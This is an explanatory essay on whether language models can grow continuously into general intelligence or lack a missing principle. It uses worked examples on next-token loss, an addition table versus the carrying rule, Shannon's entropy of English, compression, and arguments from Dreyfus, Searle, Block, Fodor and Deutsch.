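# Language models and general intelligence: a matter of degree, or a missing concept?

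## What the two positions claim

A language model is a computer program that learns to predict text. The large models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude write code, translate and answer exam questions, although the first and longest part of their training is only predicting text. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, usually means a machine that can learn and solve problems in all domains, including ones nobody prepared it for. Researchers disagree about what separates language models from AGI.

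On one view, predicting text well already takes some understanding of what the text is about. Better predictors understand more, and larger models with incremental changes will close the remaining gap to general intelligence. On the opposing view, general intelligence depends on a principle of thinking or learning that nobody has found yet. Language models lack it whatever their size, and adding a memory or a planner will not supply it. Many researchers hold a position between these two. They expect that size alone will not be enough, but think that adding some known type of component could close the gap.

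### Predicting the next token

A language model is a neural network, a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values called parameters. Software first splits text into tokens, which can be words, pieces of words, digits or punctuation marks. Given the text so far, the network assigns a probability to every token that could come next. During pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, a program compares these probabilities with the token that actually came next and adjusts the parameters slightly to make that token more probable. It repeats this over a huge body of text.

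Loss measures how badly the predictions went. Suppose that a page contains the line "47 + 85 = 132", that each digit is one token, and that the model has the line as far as "47 + 85 = 13". If it gives "2" a probability of 1/2, its surprise at the "2" is −log₂(1/2), or 1 bit. A probability of 1/4 would have meant 2 bits, and 1/8 would have meant 3. The loss is the average over all N tokens of the text:

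L = −(1/N) Σ log₂ p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁)

Here xᵢ is the token in place i, and p is the probability the model gave it in view of everything before it. Three tokens with probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8 give a loss of 2 bits. Lower is better. (Engineers usually take the natural logarithm, which changes only the unit.)

A model that knows no arithmetic and spreads its probability evenly over the ten digits has a loss of about 3.3 bits on each digit of an answer, while a model that can add has a loss close to zero. A model can therefore predict text better by learning to add, or by gaining any other knowledge that makes text less surprising. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, bases his case on this. He argues, as Musser reported in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* (September 2026), that predicting the next word requires grammar and a good deal of knowledge about the world,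 and that language is an "AGI-complete" task, meaning that mastering it opens the way to a much broader capacity.

The loss is an average, though, so it can fall smoothly whether or not the model has gained a particular ability. If one token in 10,000 is a digit in the answer to a sum, learning to add perfectly lowers the average loss by about 0.0003 bits.

Developers now also train models after pretraining, using examples of good answers and people's ratings of the models' output. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the model attempts tasks whose answers a program can check, such as arithmetic or coding problems, and training reinforces the attempts that succeed. The finished model runs inside a harness, the software that manages its memory, its tools and repeated calls to it. An argument about what text prediction alone can produce does not automatically apply to such a system.

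### A table and a rule

Addition illustrates the dispute on a small scale. A table of all sums of two whole numbers from 0 to 99 has 100 × 100 = 10,000 entries. It lists 132 for 47 + 85 but has no entry for 347 + 285.

Schoolchildren learn a different method. They start at the right, add the two digits in the column together with any carry, write down the last digit and carry the 1 if there is one. For 347 + 285:

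- 7 + 5 = 12, so write 2 and carry 1
- 4 + 8 + 1 = 13, so write 3 and carry 1
- 3 + 2 + 1 = 6, so write 6, and the answer is 632.

This column rule needs a table of 200 entries, covering the 100 ordered pairs of digits both with and without a carry. The same table applies to every column, so the rule works for numbers of any length.

Now let the table grow, and test it on numbers of up to three digits, which make 1,000,000 possible sums.

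| What the system stores | Sums of up to three digits answered correctly | Sums of up to four digits answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 sums | 1% | 0.01% |
| 250,000 sums | 25% | 0.25% |
| 500,000 sums | 50% | 0.5% |
| 1,000,000 sums | 100% | 1% |
| Column rule, 200 entries | 100% | 100% |

The table with a million entries is the same kind of thing as the table with ten thousand. Adding entries never turns it into the rule for addition, even though the middle column alone shows steady progress towards perfect addition.

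Nobody fills in a neural network entry by entry, as they would a table. Training adjusts parameters that all the sums share. If the network is too small to store a million answers, something like the column rule would get them right with far less storage, and many small adjustments might produce it without anyone having explained carrying. Training might instead produce a set of shortcuts that work only for sums of the lengths in the training data. Correct answers on three-digit sums are consistent with either outcome. Testing longer sums helps only partly, since a system that fails at twenty digits may have the rule but lose its place, and a system that succeeds may have used a calculator.

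### What counts as general intelligence

Whether the gap exists at all depends on the definition. These are the main ones in use:

- Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, two AI researchers, distilled some 70 definitions into one, which Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025), in *On the Measure of a Model*, take up: intelligence is an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments.
- OpenAI's charter sets an economic standard, "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?* sets this beside a 2023 proposal from Google DeepMind with six levels, from "No AI" to "Superhuman". On that scale ChatGPT already counted as "emerging AGI", at least equal to an unskilled person on many non-physical tasks.
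- In the Turing test, a judge converses in writing and decides who is human. Johnson, writing for the University of California, reports that judges took the language model GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time, more often than they did the actual people.
- Other definitions turn on how a system learns. Joscha Bach, one of the early AGI researchers, told Musser that a truly intelligent system would have read far less than people have and would learn better. François Chollet likewise defines intelligence by how efficiently a system acquires new skills.

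There are also definitions by a list of human mental abilities, and physical tests such as making coffee in a stranger's kitchen.

By some of these standards, AGI arrived years ago. Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig argued in 2023 that it had, because language models could do things nobody had directly trained them to do. They separate generality from level of ability, so a pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, and the first large language models were general even though they were barely articulate. OpenAI suggested that AGI had arrived or was imminent when it released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. Ben Goertzel, another early AGI researcher, has been using Astra and told Musser that it only does faster what he could do himself, and that it lacks a creative spark. Goertzel could agree with Agüera y Arcas and Norvig about every test result and still disagree with them about AGI.

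Dhar and colleagues trace much of this to two meanings of "intelligent". A system may count as intelligent because it does well across many tasks, or because it has some hidden property that explains why it does well. They favour the former, partly because tests designed to measure intelligence predicted poorly how people rated the same models and how the models did on practical work. Their basic measure is average success:

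E_G(M) = average of f_M(t) over tasks t drawn from Q

Here f_M(t) is model M's performance on task t, from 0 to 1, and Q is the distribution of tasks. The choice of Q can greatly change a model's score. The table of 10,000 sums gets 1 if Q covers two-digit numbers and 0.01 if it covers all numbers up to three digits, while the column rule gets 1 either way.

They also propose to judge generality by how success spreads over difficulty. A system with a narrower spread counts as more general, because a narrow spread means it succeeds on everything easy and then drops cleanly. If difficulty is the number of digits, the formula oddly ranks the column rule as less general than the two-digit table. The table's success drops cleanly at three digits, while the rule's success never drops, so its spread has no limit. The formula captures how predictable a system's limits are, but it is a poor measure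 of how far the system's ability reaches.

Their claim that a hidden property adds nothing to evaluation is also too strong, at least for sums. Someone who knows that a system uses the column rule can predict its success on sums of untested lengths. It is unclear whether intelligence as a whole has any such property. Alison Gopnik, a psychologist at Berkeley, told Scientific American that general intelligence, "artificial or natural", does not exist, because different problems require different abilities and some of those abilities conflict. If she is right, there is no single missing principle.

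### Three senses of "continuous"

People who call intelligence a matter of degree may mean any of three things, and evidence for one is often weak evidence for another.

Continuity in score means that measured performance rises gradually, without jumps. The growing table has it.

Continuity in mechanism means that the stronger system does the same kind of thing internally as the weaker one, only more of it or better. A table that grows from 10,000 entries to a million is continuous in this sense, but switching from the table to the column rule is a break.

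Continuity in path means that incremental changes lead from the weaker system to the stronger one, however the internal mechanism changes along the way. A network that starts by memorising sums and ends up carrying digits has followed a continuous path, even though it switched to a different mechanism.

Scores can mislead in both directions. Suppose a model gets each digit of a ten-digit answer right 90% of the time, independently of the others, and the test counts only wholly correct answers. The model will pass about 35% of the time. At 99% per digit, it will pass about 90% of the time, so a modest gain in per-digit accuracy can look like a leap in ability.

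People who claim that language models can grow into general intelligence need to show only that a continuous path leads there, not that present models already think as people do. If their opponents show that a model answers by something like lookup, they have established a difference in mechanism, but they must still argue that training cannot overcome it.

### What might be missing

If something is missing, it may be only more of the same, whether that means more entries in the table or, in a language model, more parameters, data and computing power.

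The missing concept may be an add-on module, a separate part attached to an otherwise unchanged system. Someone could connect an adding machine to the addition table, and the combined system would give correct sums of any length. Language models already call other programs in this way for tasks they do poorly. But the table itself would be no better at adding, and the adding machine would not help with multiplication. Someone who already understood carrying would also have had to build the machine.

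The missing concept may instead be a principle, like carrying in arithmetic. Carrying replaces the large table of sums rather than adding to it, because 200 entries are then enough to produce the same answers as a million or more.

Those who believe in a missing principle say that nobody knows what principle general thought relies on, as addition relies on carrying, so nobody can build a module that contains it. The natural reply is that training might find the principle without anyone knowing it first, as it might find the column rule from enough sums. The addition example can't settle the disagreement. It shows that training could conceivably find a rule by small steps when the rule is short and every exercise has a correct answer available, but general intelligence may not meet either condition.

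### How researchers divide

Some researchers at the large laboratories have argued strongly for scaling up current methods. Reed and colleagues claimed in a 2022 DeepMind paper, quoted in *Position* (2026), that scaling data, computing power and parameters can produce an agent that handles many tasks and adapts to still more with little extra data. *Position* itself argues against relying on one ever larger model. It treats the scaling laws, the measured relations between a model's size and its loss, as evidence of shrinking returns. Nick Frosst, a founder of the AI company Cohere, makes a more basic objection. In remarks that Slashdot reposted, he says that today's systems predict the next word or pixel, and that people do something very different.

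The most quoted figure on opinion in the field comes from a survey that the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, ran for its March 2025 report on the future of AI research. About 76% of respondents thought it "unlikely" or "very unlikely" that "scaling up" current AI approaches could lead to AGI, as Landymore describes the question in *Majority of AI Researchers Say Tech Industry Is Pouring Billions*. The survey had 475 respondents (AAAI, 2025). About 20% were students, 67% worked mainly in academia and 19% in corporate research, and 53% were in North America.

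Press reports overstated the result. Live Science's *Current AI models a 'dead end' for human-level intelligence, scientists agree* replaced "current AI approaches" with large language models, a narrower category. Gizmodo's *AI Experts Say We're on the Wrong Path to Achieving Human-Like AI* reported the figure as 76% of all 475 respondents. But respondents chose which topics to answer. Slightly over 55% answered the questions on reasoning, and 31% answered those on AI with a physical body. The 76% may therefore be a share of a smaller group with a particular interest in AGI.

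Even at face value, the figure counts everyone who doubts that more of the same will produce AGI, whether or not they believe in an undiscovered principle. A researcher who expects present systems to reach AGI after a series of modest design changes could also have answered "unlikely". Other answers in the survey point towards combining known methods. RTInsights' *New Survey Shows Cautious Optimism for AGI* (2025) reports that 84% of respondents thought neural networks alone insufficient for AGI. In AAAI's summary, 61.8% estimated that at least half the techniques needed for human-level reasoning would have to come from symbolic AI, the older tradition of explicit rules, such as a written-out column rule.

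The answers also predate the models of 2026, and no later survey appears to have asked the same question. Expert surveys more often ask for dates. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reviews several of them. In a 2022 survey, the median researcher gave even odds of high-level machine intelligence, meaning machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people, by 2060. In a similar survey in 2023, the corresponding date was 2047. Answers varied substantially with the framing of the question, and whether a respondent expects larger models, a new component or a new idea to come first cannot be inferred from a date.

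## Prediction as a measure of intelligence, and the first objections, 1948–2006

Claude Shannon, the mathematician who founded information theory, treated text as something to predict long before modern language models existed. In 1948 he produced imitation English by drawing letters or words at random, with probabilities that depended on the ones just before them. *AI and humanity's long conversation* (2026) points out that, in today's vocabulary, he was attempting next-token prediction. In one of his samples, which begins "THE HEAD AND IN FRONTAL ATTACK ON AN ENGLISH WRITER", each word depends only on the previous one, so neighbouring words fit together but the whole has no meaning.

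### Shannon's guessing game

Three years later, Shannon used human readers to measure how predictable real English is. In *Prediction and Entropy of Printed English* (1951), a reader guessed an unfamiliar passage letter by letter, with the space counted as a 27th letter, and learned the correct letter after each guess. In one passage, the reader guessed 89 of 129 letters correctly, or 69%.

Shannon attributed this to familiarity with words, idioms, clichés and grammar. His example suggests that knowledge of the world helped too. The passage began "The room was not very light a small oblong", and once the reader had the letters "rea", they guessed the rest of "reading lamp" without a mistake. Grammar would also allow a reading desk, but a dim room makes a lamp more likely. If grammar alone left 16 equally likely nouns and knowledge of rooms and lamps cut them to 2, the surprise at the noun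 would fall from 4 bits to 1.

To turn guesses into bits, Shannon had readers keep guessing each letter until they got it right. With 100 letters of preceding text, the first guess was right 80 times out of 100. If qᵢ is the share of letters that took i guesses, the average uncertainty per letter, H, lies between two bounds:

Σ i(qᵢ − qᵢ₊₁) log₂ i ≤ H ≤ −Σ qᵢ log₂ qᵢ

The counts give a range for H because different kinds of uncertainty can produce the same counts. Suppose a reader needs one guess for 3/4 of the letters and two for the rest. If the reader faces odds of 3 to 1 between two candidates at every letter, H is about 0.81 bits. If the reader is certain of half the letters and finds two candidates equally likely for each of the others, H is 0.5 bits. The formulas give these two values as the bounds.

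Shannon's figures for English fall as the predictor can use more of the text:

| What the predictor knows | Bits per letter |
|---|---|
| Only that there are 27 symbols | 4.76 |
| How common each letter is | 4.03 |
| The previous letter | 3.32 |
| The previous two letters | 3.1 |
| The previous 100 letters, read by a person | 0.6 to 1.3 |

He warned of considerable sampling error. Cover and King (1978), in *A Convergent Gambling Estimate of the Entropy of English*, had people bet on the next letter instead of guessing it, because the size of a bet shows the probability a person assigns to a letter, not only how they rank it. According to the information theorist Kontoyiannis, they estimated the entropy at 1.25 to 1.35 bits.

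Researchers can now run the same game with language models on much longer passages. Scheibner, Smith and Bialek (2025), in *Large language models and the entropy of English*, tested four models and got entropy estimates within Shannon's bounds when the models had 100 characters of preceding text. On web text the estimates kept falling slowly as the preceding text grew to about 10,000 characters, so text several pages back can still help predict the next letter. On poems they seemed to level off.

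Zhong, Sivan and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Chunking and the Entropy of Natural Language*, looked for the source of this predictability. On 925 stories, a language model's average surprise was 2.56 nats per token (a nat is the natural-logarithm equivalent of a bit), or roughly 1 bit per letter. They then modelled a story as a tree in which the whole text splits into at most four parts and each part splits again, down to single words. The uncertainty about where the splits fall came to about 2.5 nats per token. The match suggests that a story's organisation accounts for much of its unpredictability, but doesn't establish it.

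### From prediction to compression

Shannon also noticed that good predictions can be used to shorten text. If a reader has an identical twin who guesses exactly the same way, the twin needs only the letters that the reader got wrong and can fill in the rest.

Computers do this with arithmetic coding, which represents a whole text as one number between 0 and 1. Suppose the text is "AB" and a predictor gives the next symbol a probability of 1/2 for A, 1/4 for B and 1/4 for C. The A selects the lower half of the interval, from 0 to 1/2. If the predictor then gives the same probabilities again, the B selects the third quarter of that half, from 1/4 to 3/8. This smaller interval is 1/2 × 1/4 = 1/8 wide, and three binary digits are enough to identify it. The receiver runs the same predictor to recover the text from those digits.

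A symbol with probability p takes about −log₂ p bits to encode, and a text takes the sum over its symbols, as *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) sets out for language models. The loss is that sum divided by the number of tokens, so training a model to a lower loss is the same as training it to compress text better. The model does not need to have seen the text before. In *Nacrith*, Tacconelli (2026) took a document that appeared after the model's training had ended and compressed it to 0.723 bits per byte, where a byte is roughly one character.

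In 1964, the American mathematician Ray Solomonoff worked out what the best possible predictor would be. It uses every computer program whose output begins with the data so far, and combines their predictions, giving a program of n bits the weight 2⁻ⁿ, so shorter programs count for far more. A program that lists 1,000 digits of π needs about 3,300 bits. If a program that calculates π takes 500 bits, its weight is 2²⁸⁰⁰ times as great, and its prediction for the next digit dominates.

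Solomonoff proved that this method learns any pattern a computer could produce. If the shortest description of the process behind a binary sequence takes K bits, the expected squared errors of the method's predictions add up to less than about 0.35K, even over an endless sequence. But no computer can run the method in full, because it would have to know which of infinitely many programs ever produce the data. Real predictors search a much smaller space, and the theorem guarantees nothing about what they will find.

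### The Hutter Prize

Marcus Hutter, whose definition of intelligence with Shane Legg appears above, started a compression contest in 2006. Entrants had to compress 100 megabytes of Wikipedia without losing a character. In 2020 he raised the size to one gigabyte and the prize fund from €50,000 to €500,000. As of April 2026, the record was 110,793,128 bytes, or about 0.89 bits per byte of the original text, according to the Hutter Prize's *500'000€ Prize for Compressing Human Knowledge*. Kaido Orav and Byron Knoll set it in September 2024.

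Hutter argues in the Hutter Prize's *Human Knowledge Compression Contest* that whoever compresses better predicts better, and that an agent needs good predictions to act well. He illustrates the role of understanding with an encyclopedia passage that has words missing. Pattern matching can fill some of the gaps, but one gap comes before the word "types", with two types listed after it, and a reader needs to understand counting to fill it. Prediction is only part of intelligence in this argument, because an agent must also choose actions, which the contest doesn't test.

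The size of each entry includes the program that unpacks the file, which favours the column rule over the addition table. If the file contained a million sums, a table of the answers would take up the space it saved in the file, while a program with the column rule would stay small.

The same rule excludes large language models. GPT-3, OpenAI's model of 2020, has 175 billion parameters, which take up 350 gigabytes at two bytes each, while the file to be compressed is one gigabyte. *Towards a Better Hutter Prize* calculates that a model that is one terabyte larger and saves 0.01 bits per byte reduces the total size only if there are more than 800 terabytes of text. The essay says the contest has had almost no visible influence on mainstream AI. Hutter answers that a network could start untrained and learn as it works through the file, so that only its short training program would count. Large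 networks have achieved excellent results this way, but they are too slow for the contest.

Compression closely tracks test results if model size isn't counted. In *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) had 31 models compress recent web pages, computer code and mathematics papers, and compared the results with scores on 12 benchmarks. The correlation between bits per character and average score was about −0.95 in each area, so models that needed fewer bits tended to score higher. They used only pretrained models that had not been fine-tuned, and left out weakly trained ones. The result shows that compression ranks language models well, but because they tested only language models, it doesn't show whether the relationship extends to general intelligence.

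Comparisons with people give less support to Hutter's idea. He suggested that if a program compressed Wikipedia better than a human, it would also predict better and so should be smarter, and that most people would accept performance above the human level as AGI. In *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction*, Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues (2022) had 60 people guess the next token in web text, 18,530 times in all. They got 29% right, and GPT-3 got 56%. Even a model with 125 million parameters, tiny by later standards, beat every participant. Seven people who practised for about five hours did no better than the rest.

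Tokens are an unfamiliar unit for people, and the gap shrank considerably when only whole words counted. Models may also predict better because they store more general knowledge than any person, and could still be poor at planning, as *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (2024) notes. But nobody took the 125-million-parameter model for a general intelligence, so predicting web text better than people do on average is not enough for general intelligence. A defender of prediction can still argue that average performance is the wrong measure, since most tokens test spelling, phrasing and the frequency of names, and few depend on reasoning.

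### The first-step fallacy

In the 1960s, the logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel used the term "first-step fallacy" for the mistake of treating early successes in AI as progress towards its final goal. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, who wrote *What Computers Can't Do* (1972), took up the term. *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (Mitchell, 2021) quotes his rejection of the idea that "we have been inching along a continuum at the end of which is AI". His brother Stuart, an engineer, compared this idea to claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards landing on the moon.

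Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, listed as the first of four fallacies the idea that narrow intelligence is on a continuum with general intelligence. People had hailed the chess computer Deep Blue, IBM's Watson and then GPT-3 as steps toward general intelligence. Mitchell explained that a success can mislead because a network may learn shortcuts, statistical associations that produce the right answers for the wrong reasons and fail when the situation changes. She left open whether more layers and more data could produce understanding or "something more fundamental is missing".

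The inference from a first step is sometimes sound. In 1926 Robert Goddard's first liquid-fuelled rocket rose about 12 metres, which is lower than many trees. By height alone a monkey was ahead of it. But physicists already had an equation for rockets:

Δv = vₑ ln(m₀/m₁)

Δv is the speed a rocket gains, vₑ is the speed of its exhaust, and m₀ and m₁ are its mass before and after burning the fuel. Engineers could calculate the speed needed to reach the moon and the combination of fuel, exhaust speed and stages that would supply it. The equation sets no maximum height, whereas trees stop growing at a little over 100 metres.

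Goddard's step counted as progress because a theory, independent of the success itself, gave reason to expect the same method to work over the remaining distance. Without such a theory, a long record of success gives some support for that expectation, provided that the remaining cases resemble those already covered. The growing addition table improved steadily up to three digits, but anyone who extrapolated from that record to four digits would have been wrong.

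The scaling laws published from 2020 on predict a model's loss, but no equation connects that loss to general intelligence. Inferring general intelligence from a lower loss therefore takes a further argument, which modern proponents of continuity try to supply. Dreyfus's objection is also limited. It shows that early success doesn't prove the route is right, but it leaves open whether language models are more like the tree or the rocket, and anyone who calls them a tree needs evidence about how they work.

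### Searle's Chinese room

In 1980 the philosopher John Searle argued that no computer program is enough for understanding. He imagined himself in a room with a rulebook in English and baskets of Chinese characters. People outside pass in questions in Chinese, which he can't read. He follows rules that identify the characters only by shape, and passes out answers that look like a native speaker's, but he still doesn't understand any Chinese. Searle argued that a computer running a program is in the same position, because it also just follows rules about symbols.

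The systems reply holds that Searle is only one part of the room, like the processor in a computer, and that the understanding belongs to the whole system, including the rulebook and his notes. Searle answered that he could memorise the rulebook and do all the work in his head, and that he would then be the whole system and still not understand Chinese. Defenders of the systems reply say that two systems would then share one brain, and that Searle's report that he doesn't understand Chinese covers only the one that speaks English.

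Neither side has found a way to settle this, and the intuition Searle relies on gets weaker when we calculate how long the person in the room would have to work. GPT-3 needs roughly two arithmetic operations per parameter for each token, or 350 billion in total. At one operation per second, the person would take about 11,000 years to produce a single token, and it is hard to say what they would notice about the process.

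For the dispute about general intelligence, the argument has an odd feature: Searle grants the room perfect answers. If general intelligence means the ability to solve problems in all domains, his argument is compatible with a program that has it. It matters for those who include understanding in the definition, and for them no gain in performance could close the gap. (The octopus argument of 2020 differs in claiming that learning from text alone would also show up in wrong answers.)

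### Block's lookup table

Ned Block, another philosopher, imagined a simpler machine in 1981. Its programmers write and store every sensible conversation of a certain length. Each time the judge types something, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins with the exchange so far and replies with the next line from it. It would pass a Turing test of that length. Block concluded that the machine had no intelligence of its own, and therefore that intelligence depends on how a system produces its behaviour as well as on the behaviour itself.

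With 27 symbols, the number of strings of 1,000 characters is

27¹⁰⁰⁰ = 10^(1000 × log₁₀ 27) ≈ 10¹⁴³¹

A 1,000-character string is about 180 words long. Most such strings are gibberish, but Shannon's bounds can be used to estimate how many are plausible English. At 0.6 to 1.3 bits per letter, 1,000 letters carry 600 to 1,300 bits, so there are around 2⁶⁰⁰ to 2¹³⁰⁰ plausible strings. That is 10¹⁸¹ to 10³⁹¹, compared with roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms in the observable universe.

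Block needed his machine to be possible only in principle, but no real system could store all the conversations it would need. A program that can talk sensibly at length about whatever the judge chooses must therefore exploit regularities that many conversations share. Similarly, there are 10⁴⁰ pairs of numbers with up to 20 digits, so a program that adds them reliably can't be looking up every answer in a table.

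It is uncertain how much better than a lookup table such a system is. A system can store far less than a full table and still rely on a large collection of shallow patterns. It can also memorise a fixed test of a few thousand questions if the answers were in its training data. The number of possible conversations is therefore evidence against lookup in open-ended use, but does little to rule it out as the explanation for a score on a published test.

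### Systematicity as a test

In 1988 Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn based an objection to neural networks on what they called systematicity, the fact that anyone who understands "John loves Mary" also understands "Mary loves John". To explain it, they proposed that the mind represents John, Mary and loving as separate parts and combines them by rules, so anyone who can form one of the thoughts can form the other. They argued that a neural network could learn to handle one sentence without the other, and that a network designed so that it had to handle both would merely be a way of building a system of symbols and rules.

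Supporters of neural networks, then known as connectionists, replied in several ways. Paul Smolensky showed how a network could represent structure without separate symbols. The network has one pattern of numbers for each role, such as the one who loves, and one for each person. It multiplies each role's pattern by the pattern for the person who fills it, then adds up the products. "John loves Mary" and "Mary loves John" therefore get different sums, though both are built from the same patterns. Others trained networks and tested them on new combinations. *Jump to better conclusions* (2018) calls the results inconclusive. Some networks failed to generalise to new pairs, while others behaved systematically.

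Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni gave the argument a standard test in *Generalization without systematicity* (2017), which came out in final form in 2018. Their data set, SCAN, consists of simple commands and the actions that carry them out, so "jump twice" becomes JUMP JUMP. They trained recurrent networks, which read a sequence one element at a time, and varied what they held back for the test:

- With a random selection of commands held back, the networks were almost perfectly accurate.
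- With the longer action sequences held back, they did very poorly.
- With every combination of "jump" held back, they also did very poorly. They had seen "jump" alone, and "walk twice", but could not manage "jump twice".

A person who learns the new adjective "daxy" can immediately use it in any number of sentences. Lake and Baroni thought networks probably needed so much training data partly because they lacked this ability. *Jump to better conclusions* argues that their test, SCAN, doesn't necessarily require strong generalisation. *Compositionality decomposed* (2019) recounts that when Lake, Baroni and a colleague changed the test so that networks only had to rearrange familiar words, as in "jump around right", the networks still didn't learn to combine them systematically. Changes to the networks' design helped in part. In *Compositional generalization in a deep seq2seq model by separating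 syntax and semantics* (2019), a network that processed syntax separately from meaning did substantially better. Hybrid systems go further in the same direction by adding explicit symbols.

In 2023 Lake and Baroni got much better results by changing how they trained a standard transformer, the type of network behind today's language models. They gave it a long series of small tasks, each with its own invented words and rules, a few worked examples, and new combinations to solve. Memorising the words of one task therefore did not help with the next. In a comparable task with 14 examples, people got about 81% of the answers right. The network did about as well and made similar mistakes. It also solved the "jump" test almost perfectly, but still failed on sequences longer than those in its training.

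These results count against the strong reading of Fodor and Pylyshyn, on which a network needs built-in symbols to be systematic. An ordinary network can become systematic through small adjustments, which is a continuous path in the sense used earlier. But Fodor and Pylyshyn originally asked why people are so regularly systematic, and a network's design doesn't explain that, since the same network can be systematic or not depending on its training. Lake and Baroni also knew which ability they wanted and designed thousands of exercises that rewarded it, whereas nobody has a comparable list of what exercises for general intelligence should reward.

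## Accounts on which general intelligence is all or nothing, from 2008

Dreyfus objected to the continuum mainly because it rested on a bad inference. Anyone who goes further and claims that general intelligence is all or nothing has to identify a property that a system either has or lacks, explain the mechanism that produces it, and describe an observation that would distinguish a system that has it from one that merely performs well.

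Physicists have an account of this kind for nuclear chain reactions. When a uranium atom splits, it releases neutrons that can split further atoms. If each split causes k more on average, and k is below 1, a single split leads to a total of

1 + k + k² + k³ + … = 1/(1 − k)

That makes 2 splits for k = 0.5, 10 for k = 0.9 and 100 for k = 0.99. Above k = 1 the sum has no limit, and the reaction grows by itself. The property is a k above 1, the mechanism is neutrons causing further splits, and counting the neutrons shows how close k is to 1. In 1942 Enrico Fermi's team in Chicago stacked uranium and graphite in layers, measured the neutrons as they went, and predicted which layer would start a self-sustaining reaction.

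The layer that took the pile over the threshold was made of the same materials as the layers below it, so a continuous process can produce even a sharp difference.

### The jump to universality

The physicist David Deutsch set out the best-known account of this kind in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011). He noticed that when people improve a system step by step, it sometimes gains unlimited reach all at once, and he called this the jump to universality.

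Number systems are his main example. Roman numerals have no symbol above M, so a scribe who wants to write a million needs a thousand Ms or a new symbol. With ten digits and the rule that a digit's place determines its value, anyone can write any whole number. Archimedes came close to such a system, but stopped at 1 followed by 80 quadrillion zeros. A Fourmilab review of the book gives the alphabet as another example, since it can spell words that nobody has yet spoken.

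Computers made a similar jump. Charles Babbage designed his Difference Engine in the 1820s to calculate mathematical tables by repeated addition. His later Analytical Engine would have followed any sequence of instructions, including ones that depended on earlier results. Given enough memory and time, such a machine can carry out any computation that any other computer can.

Deutsch points out that the people who made these jumps were often trying to solve some narrower problem. His examples are therefore evidence that people can reach universality without aiming for it. Yet according to a talk summary from the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence's *Knowledge Creation and its Risks*, he has maintained that progress in AI is not progress in AGI. To hold both views, he needs a reason to think that present AI isn't progressing towards this particular jump.

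### People as universal explainers

Deutsch holds that people are universal explainers, able to understand anything that can be explained. Following the philosopher Karl Popper, he thinks people come up with explanations by guessing, looking for faults in the guesses, and guessing again, rather than by deriving them from observations.

Deutsch (2019), in *Beyond Reward and Punishment*, applies this even to imitation. Someone who watches another person cut a groove in a piece of wood and put dry kindling in it can copy the method only after guessing what it is for. He considers Bayesian updating, the standard rule for revising probabilities in the light of evidence, inadequate for this, because it can refine existing guesses or choose among them but can't produce a new one. For a guess h and evidence e, the rule is

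P(h | e) = P(e | h) P(h) / Σ P(e | h′) P(h′)

where the sum covers every guess h′ under consideration. Suppose an onlooker thinks that the groove is either decoration, with probability 0.6, or a drain, with probability 0.4. Kindling would be surprising either way, with a probability of 0.01 for decoration and 0.02 for a drain. When the kindling appears, the probability of a drain rises to 0.008/0.014, or 57%. The onlooker now favours the drain, and no further updating will suggest making a fire.

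Solomonoff's ideal predictor never needs a new guess because it starts with every possible program, but no computer can run it in full. A real thinker has to find the few good guesses among a vast number of useless ones. "Conjecture and criticism" is a name for this ability and doesn't explain how it works. By Deutsch's own rule in the book, someone who can't program a thing hasn't understood it, and he says nobody can yet program creativity.

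His essay *Creative blocks* (2012) calls the difference between human brains and all other physical systems qualitative. He thought it plausible that a single idea was missing, though it would have to be an exceptionally good one. He compared expecting AGI without understanding how it works to expecting a skyscraper to fly once it is tall enough. The comparison has the same weakness as Stuart Dreyfus's monkey, since nobody has shown why a better language model couldn't create explanations.

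*Why I no longer find rationalist AI safety arguments*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, tries to fill this gap by applying Deutsch's theory to language models. It argues that people invent explanations that past data did not contain, while language models only remix their training text. But the word "remix" doesn't explain the difference, because every new theory in English also rearranges existing words. The post would need to say which rearrangements count as inventions and why a trained network can't produce them.

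### Why computational universality is not enough

A result by Dale Schuurmans, a computer scientist at Google and the University of Alberta, rules out general-purpose computation as the relevant difference between people and language models. Deutsch could be read as saying that people have a general-purpose computer in their heads and language models don't.

In *Memory Augmented Large Language Models are Computationally Universal* (2023), Schuurmans connected a Google language model with 540 billion parameters to an external memory, without changing any of the parameters. He then had it imitate a known universal Turing machine, a simple device that reads and writes symbols on an unlimited tape and can carry out any computation. The machine has 15 internal states and two symbols, so it needs rules for only 30 combinations. At each step:

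- The surrounding program gives the model a prompt for the current state, together with the symbol at the current position in memory.
- The model replies with the symbol to write, the direction to move and the next state.
- The program carries out the reply and starts again with the new state.

The model ran without randomness, so the same prompt always got the same reply. Schuurmans therefore only had to check the finite set of prompts to know that the system would follow the rules for any number of steps.

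We can infer very little about the model's intelligence from the result. A table with 30 entries could replace the model, as could Searle in his room with a rulebook and enough paper. Even simpler systems can be universal, including a row of black and white cells in which each cell's next colour depends on its current colour and those of its two neighbours.

Deutsch argues that because any universal computer can run whatever another can, human brains can think anything an AGI can, apart from limits of speed and memory that technology can remove. By the same reasoning, a language model with an external memory could run the program of a human mind if someone wrote that program down. Explanatory universality must therefore be a property of particular programs, and Deutsch has not specified which ones have it.

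He does suggest one property that an AGI's program must have: nobody can prove from its starting state what it will never think, short of running it. Many programs without any intelligence share this property. For example, a few lines of code can search for an even number above 2 that is not the sum of two primes, and mathematicians don't know whether the search will ever end.

### Why Deutsch distrusts tests

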